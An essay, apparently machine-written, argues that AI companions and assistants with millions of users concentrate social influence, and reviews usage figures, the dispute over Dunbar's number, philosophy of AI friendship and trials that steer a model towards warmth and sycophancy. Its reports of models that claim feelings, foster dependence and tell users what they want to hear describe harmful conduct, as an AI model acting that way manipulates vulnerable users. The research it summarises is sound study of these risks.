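# AI systems with millions of personal relationships as a concentration of social influence

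## AI companions, assistants and the argument about their influence

An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational computer system that a company builds or markets for a continuing personal relationship. An assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose conversational system that people use for tasks such as writing, programming and looking things up. Some users also treat it as a friend or a partner. Both kinds of system hold private conversations with very large numbers of people at once. One company, the provider, runs each system and can change, sell or withdraw it. Several writers have argued that this arrangement concentrates social influence in a way without close precedent. Influence here means the difference a source makes to what someone believes, wants or does.

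Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) depicted an AI with many simultaneous personal relationships years before such products were common. Theodore, a lonely man in a near-future Los Angeles, falls in love with Samantha, the voice of an operating system he has bought. Late in the story he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment, "people or OS's or anything". In Jonze's screenplay she answers that she is talking to 8,316 others, and then that she is in love with 641 others. The film analysis website Film Colossus gives the same numbers for the finished film. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together, so Theodore's neighbour Amy loses hers at the same time as he loses Samantha.

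Samantha is a single character across all her conversations, and she leaves because she and the other operating systems have decided to. ChatGPT and Replika run their conversations with different users separately, and the company behind each one decides what changes and what ends.

### What the user is talking to

People who write to an AI companion every evening tend to experience it as one partner with a name, a temperament and a shared past, but the software behind it has separable parts.

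AI companions and assistants are built on a model, a program trained on large amounts of text that reads a passage and continues it piece by piece. The provider trains it further to reply in a certain manner. One model typically serves many users, and an ordinary conversation does not change it. The model retains nothing after each reply, so anything it appears to remember must be given to it again as text.

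Some of that text is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It can set the tone, rule out subjects or tell the model what to call itself. The persona is the name, character and manner that the system presents to a user. On Replika, the user chooses much of the persona. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) describes how users name the character, design its avatar and specify the relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. A user can also keep several characters at once. Memory is stored information from earlier conversations that the system uses in later ones.

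Suppose a woman writes to her AI companion that she has slept badly. The software combines her message with the system prompt, the description of the companion's character, the last few messages and a saved note that she has a job interview on Thursday, then sends it all to the model. The model generates a question about whether she is worried about Thursday. The software may then save a note about the bad night. The woman experiences the reply as a friend remembering something important, while the provider runs the same model on many millions of such requests that day.

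These parts can be separated, and users notice when they are. In 2026, Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* profiled Sara Megan Kay, who met her AI husband, Jack, on Replika in 2021 and has since used other AI tools to converse with him and make pictures of him. In August 2025, users kept the product but lost the model when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. They still had their accounts and old conversations, but Manoli and colleagues recount that so many people complained that OpenAI temporarily restored the model and worked on making its successor warmer.

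A company can also shape a model's manner without writing any instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which they directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A more relationship-seeking model showed more warmth, claimed feelings or experiences of its own and signalled investment in the user. They chose this method over a prompt partly because participants could not easily talk the model out of it. A user can therefore pick a companion's name and face while the provider controls its underlying behaviour.

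### How many people use them, and how closely

The line between companion and assistant is blurred in practice. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and others used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion by its function, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This definition suits a count of relationships, but most of the available figures count products marketed as companions.

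The largest user counts come from the providers. OpenAI now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. The weekly figure was 900 million in February. Google's count of monthly Gemini users passed one billion in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), but a monthly total is easier to reach than a weekly one. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and has given no total since.

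Outside estimates can be much lower than companies' own figures. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares Google's figure for May 2026, 900 million a month, with an estimate of 662 million from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The same firm put Claude at about 245 million; Anthropic publishes no count. None of these figures shows what people talked about, so a user who asked for one recipe counts the same as one who says good night to ChatGPT every evening.

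Companion apps are smaller but still widely used. Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, according to Manoli and colleagues, who don't say how many were still active. Character.AI says it handles 20,000 queries a second, which the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) puts at a fifth of Google Search's volume. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses web-traffic data from early 2025 for 110 platforms to estimate that they receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion companion-related visits a month worldwide. General-purpose assistants account for 86% of the visits in the upper estimate.

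The range is wide because it depends on the share of assistant use that resembles companionship, which Qian and colleagues put anywhere from 3.4% to 39.8%. The low figure uses Anthropic's categories of companionship, roleplay and emotional conversation, while the high one uses OpenAI's categories, which include casual conversation and small talk. Most of the difference comes from whether casual conversation is counted as companionship.

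Survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults before their trial. The Bennett School article draws on a separate British survey of 750 people, and Axios reports a survey of Americans and Britons by Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate for American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media.

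| What people reported | Share | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experience with chatbots for companionship | nearly 80% | US and UK, aged 18–34 | Axios |
| Contact with AI companions at least a few times a month | 52% | US teenagers | Knox and colleagues |
| Use for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | UK adults | Kirk and colleagues |
| The same use, weekly | 8% | UK adults | Kirk and colleagues |
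| The same use, daily | 4% | UK adults | Kirk and colleagues |
| An emotional bond or attachment to an AI system | under 10% | US and UK, aged 25–34, the highest of any age group | Axios |
| Reliance on AI for emotional support | nearly 5% | UK | Bennett School |
| Having chosen an AI companion's company over a person's | 2% | UK | Bennett School |

Among young adults, people who have tried AI companionship outnumber people who feel attached by roughly eight to one. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, three-quarters of those who had used AI this way in the past year did so less than weekly. Most used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% used a product made for companionship. These figures may overstate companionship use, because the respondents had agreed to take part in a study of talking to AI, and matching a sample to the census does not correct for that interest. But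 use may have grown since the survey, which dates from 2025 at the latest, as ChatGPT has since added hundreds of millions of users.

The weekly and daily figures are more informative about lasting influence than the share who have ever tried it, and they still represent many people. The United Kingdom has about 54 million adults, so 8% is more than four million people in one middle-sized country, divided among several providers.

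### The argument in five premises

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave an early and widely read warning about AI's influence through personal relationships in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that The Economist published in April 2023. He wrote that social media companies had fought over attention, and that the contest was now moving to intimacy because AI could "mass-produce intimate relationships with millions of people". Those relationships could then be used to sell a product or a politician. He thought the AI didn't need to feel anything, as long as the person felt attached to it. His only evidence was the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and lost his job after saying so in public. Harari asked what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it could lead someone to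 risk a career.

Harari's essay conflates several separate concerns. Part of it is about bots that pass for human in online debates, whereas people with AI companions generally know they are talking to an AI. Another part doesn't involve affection at all. Harari expected people to consult one AI adviser as an all-knowing "oracle" instead of reading newspapers or searching the web. He also described AIs fighting each other for people's affections. Rival AIs may do harm, but they would not necessarily all push people in the same direction.

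Knox and colleagues later described the effect at the level of a whole society, as a set of hypotheses for others to test. Friends and family, they note, pass on influence from people one has never met. As AI companions take up a larger share of someone's relationships, less of the influence on that person would come from other humans and more from systems that someone can control centrally. The effect would also reach people without an AI companion, through friends who have one.

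The argument that emerges from these writings, stated in full, has five premises:

1. A person can keep only a few close relationships.
2. An AI system can keep millions of them, or of something that works like them.
3. Such relationships change what people believe and do.
4. The changes run, or someone can make them run, in a common direction.
5. A few parties set that direction, and users cannot easily leave or object.

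The conclusion is that AI systems with millions of personal relationships concentrate social influence. Influence that used to be spread among everyone's friends, relatives and confidants passes partly to a handful of companies or to whoever can direct them.

Each premise can fail separately, and each failure would weaken the conclusion differently. The first premise rests largely on Dunbar's number, the proposed limit of about 150 stable relationships per person. If the limit is looser, or if preachers and radio hosts have long had something close to intimacy with their audiences, the influence of AI systems could still be large but less new.

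The phrase "something that works like them" is an important qualification in the second premise. The argument doesn't require an AI system to love anyone, but it does require users to respond to the system roughly as they respond to people they are close to. Visiting patterns suggest that this varies by product. Qian and colleagues found that people returned to mixed-use companion platforms, which combine uses such as friendship, flirtation and practical help, an average of 16 times a month for about six minutes at a time. Companion-like sessions on general-purpose assistants lasted under two minutes. Brief contact is weak evidence of a relationship, although a short conversation with someone who knows your history can matter more than a long one with a stranger.

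Even a real attachment might not change a user's opinions. Kay told Axios that she and Jack like to talk over their differences and "then make up our own minds". She may well be right about herself, but people are poor judges of whether they have been persuaded, so testing the third premise requires experiments that compare users with similar people who had no such conversations.

The fourth premise is about correlated influence, which moves many people in the same direction because it has a common source. A model that agrees with everybody would reinforce the views of socialists and libertarians alike, so the net effect of a million such conversations could be close to zero. Knox and colleagues suggest that similar systems might nudge everyone towards the same average tastes and values, but that their agreeableness might also push each user further in their own direction. They doubt that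 the two effects would cancel out, but they offer no measurement, so the premise remains open.

If only the fifth premise fails, part of the argument survives. Millions of people could drift in one direction because they all talk to similar models, without anybody having chosen the direction. That influence would be concentrated in the sense that it came from a few sources, but nobody would be wielding it. The stronger claim, that providers hold a new form of power, requires that they can steer the systems and that users have no good way to leave. Kay took Jack elsewhere, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back got it for a while. In both cases a provider had less than complete control, although the GPT-4o users needed the provider to grant their request.

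## How many close relationships one person can keep

People usually cite Dunbar's number, 150, in support of the first premise, that a person can keep only a few close relationships. The number began as a prediction from the brains of monkeys and apes, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The premise doesn't depend on it, because the hours in a day also limit how many close relationships a person can keep.

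### From primate brains to 150

In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the group sizes of different primates with the volume of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Primates with a relatively larger neocortex lived in larger groups, but group size was not linked to the ecological variables he tested. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can keep track of.

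A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the pattern to people. His data covered 36 primate genera (groups of related species), and the line that fitted them best was:

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C

N is the average group size and C is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human C is about 4.1, which gives a group size of 147.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 100.2 to 231.1. A ratio 10% higher would give a group almost 40% larger, so small errors can change the human estimate a great deal. The human ratio is also about 50% above that of any other primate, so there are no nearby data to constrain the line. Dunbar acknowledged that extrapolating this far is normally bad practice and called the exercise exploratory.

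Dunbar then searched studies of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers for groups of about the predicted size. These societies had three tiers: camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. In the nine societies with accurate counts, the middle tier averaged 148.4. The match is strikingly close, but the test was easy to pass because he asked only whether some grouping had the right size. A prediction of 40 or 1,150 would have matched one of the other tiers.

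The 150 people differ in closeness. Dunbar (2020), in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, describes nested layers of roughly 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, each about three times the size of the one inside it. According to Raptis, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Sparing User Time with a Socially-Aware Independent Metaverse Avatar*, the innermost layer holds close family and best friends, the next extends to anyone whose death would cause deep grief, and the outermost includes people contacted at least once a year. In the call records of 26,680 European mobile phone users, however, the corresponding layers held about 7, 18, 43 and 134 people, and the layer of 50 averaged 35 across several kinds of personal network. Extroverts also keep larger networks than introverts.

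*Validation of Dunbar's number in Twitter conversations* (Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani, 2011) tested whether social media had lifted the limit by making contact easier. The study used more than 380 million tweets to reconstruct 25 million conversations among 1.7 million users. It ignored follower counts and measured how many replies each user sent per contact. The average rose as users gained contacts, peaked somewhere between 100 and 200 contacts, and then fell. The number of mutual ties levelled off between 200 and 300.

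This is good evidence about attention on one website up to 2009, but weaker evidence about friendship, since people reply to strangers and see their friends elsewhere. Users beyond the peak in replies per contact still had more contacts and replied less to each one, so the peak is not a ceiling on relationships. The explanation from Gonçalves and colleagues also doesn't depend on the size of the neocortex. In their simulation, each user could handle only a limited number of messages at a time, and the peak moved in proportion to that limit. A shortage of time could produce the same pattern.

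### The dispute over the regression

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) made the most damaging criticism in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*. They reran the primate analysis with newer brain data and methods that account for common ancestry. Two closely related monkey species may have inherited both brain size and group size from the same ancestor, so they do not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

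Lindenfors and colleagues estimated an average human group size of 69, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 292, in the analysis they considered the best test of Dunbar's original claim. Their other main analyses gave averages from 16 to 109, and one interval reached 520. These ranges are too wide to support 150 or any other single number. They also pointed out that the regression predicts an average, whereas most people quote Dunbar's number as a maximum. Dunbar had argued in 1993 that the average is the better guide to what a species can sustain, because primate groups at their largest are about to split.

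Lindenfors and colleagues doubted that better data would fix the method, because food and predators strongly affect primate group size and humans organise themselves in cultural ways that monkeys lack. The anthropologists de Ruiter, Weston and Lyon had already objected on similar grounds in *Dunbar's number* (2011). They compared group sizes and kinship terms across cultures and concluded that the neocortex could not be the main explanation of how people form and manage complex groups.

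Dunbar replied in *Dunbar's number*, an article in The Conversation, that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares, the most common method, assumes that the brain measurements contain no error. If they do contain error, the fitted line is too flat and predicts too small a group for humans. On the same data, he wrote, least squares predicts a group of 71 people, and his own method, reduced major axis regression, predicts 158.

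He added two objections in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*. The first is that primates fall into four clusters, or grades, each with a steeper line of its own, and the prediction for humans should come from the grade that contains the apes. The second is that Lindenfors and colleagues had calculated where individual human groups might fall, when the question was where the average lies. An ordinary regression on his own data gives a range of 56 to 122 for the average and 26 to 246 for individual groups.

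Dunbar's line for the ape grade gives a human group size of 152.2, almost exactly the average he reports from direct counts. He describes that grade as including "all the apes and humans", so the line may have been fitted partly to the human value, in which case it isn't an independent prediction. His separate equation for apes alone gives about 140, which is still close, but his data include only four ape genera.

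Lindenfors and colleagues replied in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, published in The Conversation, that reduced major axis regression is a poor choice because it overcorrects the slope. When they applied it to their own data anyway, it gave a human group size of 290 using all primates and 404 using only monkeys and apes.

| Analysis | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993, 36 genera | 147.8 | 100.2–231.1 |
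| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred version | 69.2 | 3.8–292.0 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, same method, neocortex ratio | 108.6 | 4.6–520.0 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, generalised least squares, neocortex ratio | 42.0 | 5.2–336.3 |
| Dunbar, apes' grade only | 152.2 | 100.0–227.5 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues' answer in The Conversation, Dunbar's method, all primates | 289.8 | 226.0–371.6 |
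| The same, monkeys and apes only | 404.1 | 300.6–543.3 |

Predictions from overlapping data range from 42 to 404, mostly because of the choice of method. The regression therefore cannot establish a human limit, and Lindenfors and colleagues have the stronger argument.

Dunbar has stronger evidence from direct counts of people's contacts. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), he cites 23 studies of personal networks and communities to support a figure near 150. The personal networks in his 2020 survey, which include Christmas card lists, wedding guests and phone contacts, average between 78 and 250 people. Other methods give higher figures, such as an estimate of 291 by the anthropologist Christopher McCarty and others, which Gonçalves and colleagues mention. Wedding lists and phone logs measure different things, so the average depends partly on which counts are included. But none of these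 researchers puts a typical personal network in the thousands, and the difference between 70 and 400 hardly matters in a comparison with an AI system's millions of relationships.

### The limit set by time

If every relationship took 20 minutes a day, 150 of them would take 50 hours a day. Someone who spent all 16 waking hours on relationships could maintain 48. Raptis and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, estimate that people spend about 20% of their time socialising, or 4.8 hours a day. That is enough for 14 relationships at 20 minutes each.

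An AI system can hold its conversations in parallel, so its provider needs more computers to serve more users, but not more people to talk to them. If ten million users each talked for 20 minutes a day, their conversations would total 3.3 million hours, enough to fill the entire waking day of about 208,000 people. Twenty minutes is probably too high for a typical user. The visits that Qian and colleagues measured on mixed-use companion platforms average about three minutes a day, and at that rate ten million users would occupy about 31,000 people.

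Besides time, *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists memory, social motivation and cognitive ability as limits on how many relationships a person can keep. Dunbar argues that remembering facts about others is easier than predicting what they will do and whether they will help when needed. An AI companion may be poor at such predictions, but its software stores separate notes for each user, so adding a new user does not displace an existing one.

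A person cannot easily gain this capacity by delegating conversations to an AI. Raptis and colleagues modelled someone who sends an AI avatar to chat with friends in a virtual world. They assumed that the person must still hear a summary of each conversation, because a friendship fades into acquaintance once one side stops following it, and that the person would spend at most 50 minutes a day on these summaries. The provider of an AI companion does not face this limit, because the system can keep talking to a user, and the company can change how the system talks, without anyone at the company knowing that user.

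### Whether AI takes time from other people

Each user still has limited time for relationships. Dunbar has estimated that the closest five people receive about 40% of someone's social time and the next ten another 20%. With 4.8 hours of social time a day, that is about 23 minutes for each of the five, six minutes for each of the ten, and less than a minute for each of the rest. Someone who gives an AI companion 20 minutes a day is giving it about as much time as each of their five closest people gets. Dunbar holds that the quality of a relationship depends directly on the time given to it, although time is not the same as closeness.

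The time a user spends with an AI companion may come from watching television or lying awake, in which case the companion adds to the user's social life. It may also come from time with friends. That matters for influence because the user then hears less from people who might disagree with the AI and correct what it says.

Close relationships seem to compete with one another. Dunbar reports that people from large extended families have fewer friends. He also describes a comparison of migrants and locals in Spain. The migrants typically had fewer people to choose from, and most of them had more close ties than casual ones. If isolated people treat AI companions the same way, they will put a large share of their social time into one companion.

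The evidence on AI companions is mixed. Research reviewed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) suggests that they can relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard. Heavy and emotionally dependent use, however, can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already lack support. Isolated people may therefore benefit most from AI companions and also be most at risk from them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. That order of events is plausible, but people may also turn to AI when their friendships are already fading, and a statistical link alone cannot rule this out.

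*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence for and against the worry that AI companions displace human relationships. In a six-week study, people who used an AI companion became less lonely than people who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. In a survey of teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction. The most rigorous studies that support the worry are a four-week randomised trial and a panel that followed people for 12 months, but neither had a comparison group without AI, so researchers cannot tell how much people's social lives would have changed anyway. Even a comparison with people who received nothing would not show whether the effect was specific to AI, since 20 minutes a day of any new hobby might also cut into time with friends. For now, it is reasonable to suspect displacement among heavy users,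 but there is little basis for assuming it among the much larger number of occasional users.

### Earlier ways round the limit

People have long influenced more people than they could know. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "para-social" for the one-sided relationships that audiences form with radio and television performers. One example was a radio programme in which a woman addressed each lonely listener as if he were her lover. A listener could write to her, but she could not hear about his day and respond. On social media, a well-known person can reply to followers but is unlikely to reply to many of them. In *Being Rational or Aggressive?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2010) studied 63,292 Facebook users in New Orleans and found that ties became weaker, as measured by shared friends, once someone had more than 200 to 300 contacts. They suggested that some of these users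 were celebrities who rarely communicated with the people who had added them.

Broadcasters can also reach people through friends. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied how women in Decatur, Illinois, made up their minds about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The book describes a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders" and from them to people they know. The second step is personal and two-way, but the broadcaster doesn't control it, because an opinion leader can drop, change or argue against the message.

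Churches and political parties reach more people by having more people talk to them. A priest may know a family for decades and hear things that nobody else does. The church can train him and set doctrine, but the secrecy of confession prevents him from passing on what he hears there. A party canvasser follows a script more closely and may record the answers in a central database, but usually spends only a few minutes with a stranger. Personalised feeds, such as those on Facebook and TikTok, keep a detailed record of each user's behaviour and let one company decide what billions of people see. Users mostly respond by watching, clicking or scrolling past, and other people make most of the material.

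| Source of influence | Intimate? | Two-way? | Remembered? | Centrally steerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster or celebrity | To part of the audience | Barely | No | Yes, with one message for everyone |
| Opinion leader | Often | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Clergy | Often | Yes | Yes, by the individual priest | Partly, through doctrine and training |
| Party canvasser | Rarely | Yes, briefly | In party records | Mostly, through a script |
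| Personalised feed | No | Mainly through clicks | Yes | Yes, user by user |
| AI companion or assistant | For some users | Yes | Yes, where the product has memory | Largely, by the provider |

Each of these properties existed before AI, but their combination in one system, without a person in each conversation, is new. A large church comes closest, since it has offered millions of people intimate, remembered conversations under a common doctrine. But a bishop who wants every priest to give parishioners a new message has to persuade the priests, and some will soften it, ignore it or resign. An AI provider can change the model or the system prompt, and every conversation will use the new version from the next reply. Users' opinions may or may not then move together.

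A sceptic can fairly answer that influence on this scale is not new. When a country had only a few television channels, one broadcaster could reach much of the population in an evening, and no AI companion app has that reach. Online feeds already adapt to each person, and churches shaped private life for centuries. The sceptic can also note that few of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey turned to AI for companionship every day, and that many of those who did presumably also have families, colleagues and friends who talk to them for longer. An AI companion may provide most of the conversation for someone with no close relationships, but it is one more voice for someone who has fifteen.

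## When talking to an AI system becomes a relationship

How much an additional voice influences someone depends partly on whether they treat it as close. The second premise is that an AI system can maintain millions of relationships, or something that works like them. Philosophers mostly ask whether such a relationship is genuine, meaning that both sides care and the AI has something at stake. Psychologists mostly measure whether it functions like a relationship, with people confiding in the AI, relying on it, missing it and coming back. The argument about influence depends only on what psychologists measure, although whether the relationship is genuine affects what kind of influence results.

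### Whether the relationship is genuine

Much of the philosophical debate starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. Virtue friends wish each other well for the other's own sake. A chatbot can be useful or pleasant company, so the dispute is over whether it can be a virtue friend.

The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that a robot could plausibly be a virtue friend. People cannot inspect a friend's mind, so they judge whether a friend cares about them by how the friend behaves. If a robot consistently behaved the same way, it would be arbitrary to hold it to a stricter standard. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* replies that people have evidence besides behaviour. They know, for instance, that their friends have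 brains and bodies like their own, and that a company trained the chatbot on human writing to produce friendly replies. Caring words are therefore weaker evidence of care when they come from a chatbot. Danaher's fallback is that robots can fill other roles in friendship even if they cannot be virtue friends.

Sven Nyholm, who has long argued with Danaher about this, is more doubtful. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports his view that robots cannot create intimate connections because they have no emotions. Nyholm and Frank nonetheless conclude in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle, though hard to achieve.

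The two opponents have also written together. *The Technological Future of Love* (Nyholm, Danaher and Earp, 2021) describes three common ideas about love: that the lovers are a good match, that each values the other as irreplaceable, and that they commit themselves to each other. Today's AI companions do badly on all three. A persona that adapts to anyone is not an especially good match for one person, and the same model would be as warm to the next user. According to a University of Michigan account of Nyholm's work, commitment has to be a kind of choice, so programming a robot to follow someone around would not be enough.

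Other philosophers look for a middle position. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, calls some of these bonds "quasi-friendships", which look like friendships but lack mutual love and recognition. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree and allows some degree of it with existing robots. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) notes that Epicurean and Confucian ethics both value unequal bonds, such as those between mentor and pupil or parent and child. But a parent and child care about each other despite their different roles. On present evidence, Nyholm has the better case on whether today's systems are friends in the full sense.

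### Why influence does not depend on the answer

A victim of romance fraud may send money, change plans and cut off relatives who object, even though the fraudster does not love them. The victim's attachment is enough to give the fraudster influence, and Harari made the same point about AI.

Some evidence suggests that people who feel closer to a chatbot comply more with its requests. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of closeness people felt to a chatbot was associated with about €1 more in donations, although this may be because generous people feel closer to chatbots.

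The lack of a genuine partner matters in other ways. A friend who gives bad advice may lose the friendship, while an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Friends also change each other's minds, but an ordinary conversation leaves the AI's model unchanged. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) emphasises that the provider can rewrite how the AI behaves from outside the conversation. If millions of people each had a real friend who could learn from them, influence would be more dispersed. Nyholm's doubts therefore do not weaken the argument about concentration, and may strengthen it.

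For this argument, a person has a relationship with an AI system if they treat it as the same partner each time they return, tell it personal things, rely on it for support or judgement, and would find losing it more than an inconvenience. The AI must respond to that particular person, but it need not feel anything. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (Weber-Guskar, 2021) gives a similar definition, which requires lasting interaction, personal knowledge and an emotional attachment, such as enjoying time together.

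All four parts are needed. *Are friends electric?* describes people becoming attached to cleaning robots, and soldiers to bomb-disposal robots. But people don't ask a cleaning robot for advice on decisions such as whether to leave a job. People also rely on search engines, but they don't miss them the way they would miss a partner.

The definition also allows relationships to vary in degree and change over time. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes a woman who saw ChatGPT first as an acquaintance, then as a friend, and then as a romantic partner. After a technical failure, she "downgraded" the relationship to friendship.

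### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best available test of whether an AI's manner can produce such attachments. They varied how relationship-seeking a model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's representation of the text at one of its middle layers, v is the steering vector, and λ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues found v by training it on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm reply and one cold one. Adding the vector made the warm reply more probable, and subtracting it made the cold one more probable. They used five doses from −1 to +1 on Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta has released for others to run and modify. At a dose of zero, the model behaved as usual.

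In a separate check, 297 people perceived the model as steadily warmer as the steering grew stronger, while its coherence changed little. When simulated users asked the models to act differently, the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models following written instructions changed by about four points.

In the main trial, the 2,028 British adults from the earlier survey signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

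| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warmer models compared with colder ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The warmer models' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | Grew more with emotional topics than political ones |
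| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | Grew more with emotional topics than political ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

Participants enjoyed the warmer models less over time, yet became sadder to leave them. Psychologists call this a gap between liking and wanting, and it also appears in some addictions. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, rather than politics with a cold one, one additional person would develop this pattern. They found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health from the warmer models.

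The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Losing the study's pay of £12 an hour could also have made them a little sad, but participants with colder models were losing the same income, so pay does not explain the difference between the groups. The effects are modest, at a few points out of 100, and the average participant still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

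Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour, by letting participants choose at the end whether to leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. 44% stayed. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a single-session trial, but participants were not randomly assigned between the trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model, and the overall difference between warm and cold models was not statistically significant.

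Discussing emotional matters raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times as much as using a warmer model did. A fairly neutral assistant may therefore become important to people who bring it their personal problems, even if its provider never markets it as a companion.

Warmer models did not always produce more attachment. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at a dose of 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compared this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

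They then scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, still below the peak. A full dose was worth about 2.4 points in their tests, so at the same pace the median model would have reached the peak during 2026. This projection is rough because it assumes that the trend continued, and because the scores came from another AI model grading one reply to each of 100 test prompts.

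The steering vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. On a sycophancy test, the model scored 37% at a dose of −1.5 and 89% at +1.5. Both doses were outside the range used in the trial, but participants may have become attached partly because the warmer models agreed with them more.

### Memory and repeated contact

Kirk and colleagues found that giving an AI memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found it, even though remembering is a large part of how people show that they care. Memory moved participants' view of the AI towards "friend" by only three points. They did notice the feature, rating the AI's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. Warmth also created an impression of being known. Among participants whose AI had no memory, the warmer models seemed 13 points more personalised.

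Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar result in a trial of personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the control group's received no personal information.

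Closeness to the chatbot rose day by day by about the same amount in all three groups. Participants also reported deeper conversations over time and said they were more likely to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in participants' messages and found that the number grew faster in the memory group, although its members did not report disclosing more. This finding was exploratory, and the difference in average counts narrowly missed statistical significance.

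After the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but held steady in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a prepared profile felt more like a machine and so was a poorer substitute for a person.

Their conclusion that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation calls for some caution. They assigned personalisation at random, but everyone had five sessions, so there was no comparison group to show whether repetition caused the rise in closeness. People may instead have felt closer because they grew used to the questions or to the study. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence on repetition. They found that a month of daily contact with a warmer AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship,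 while a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

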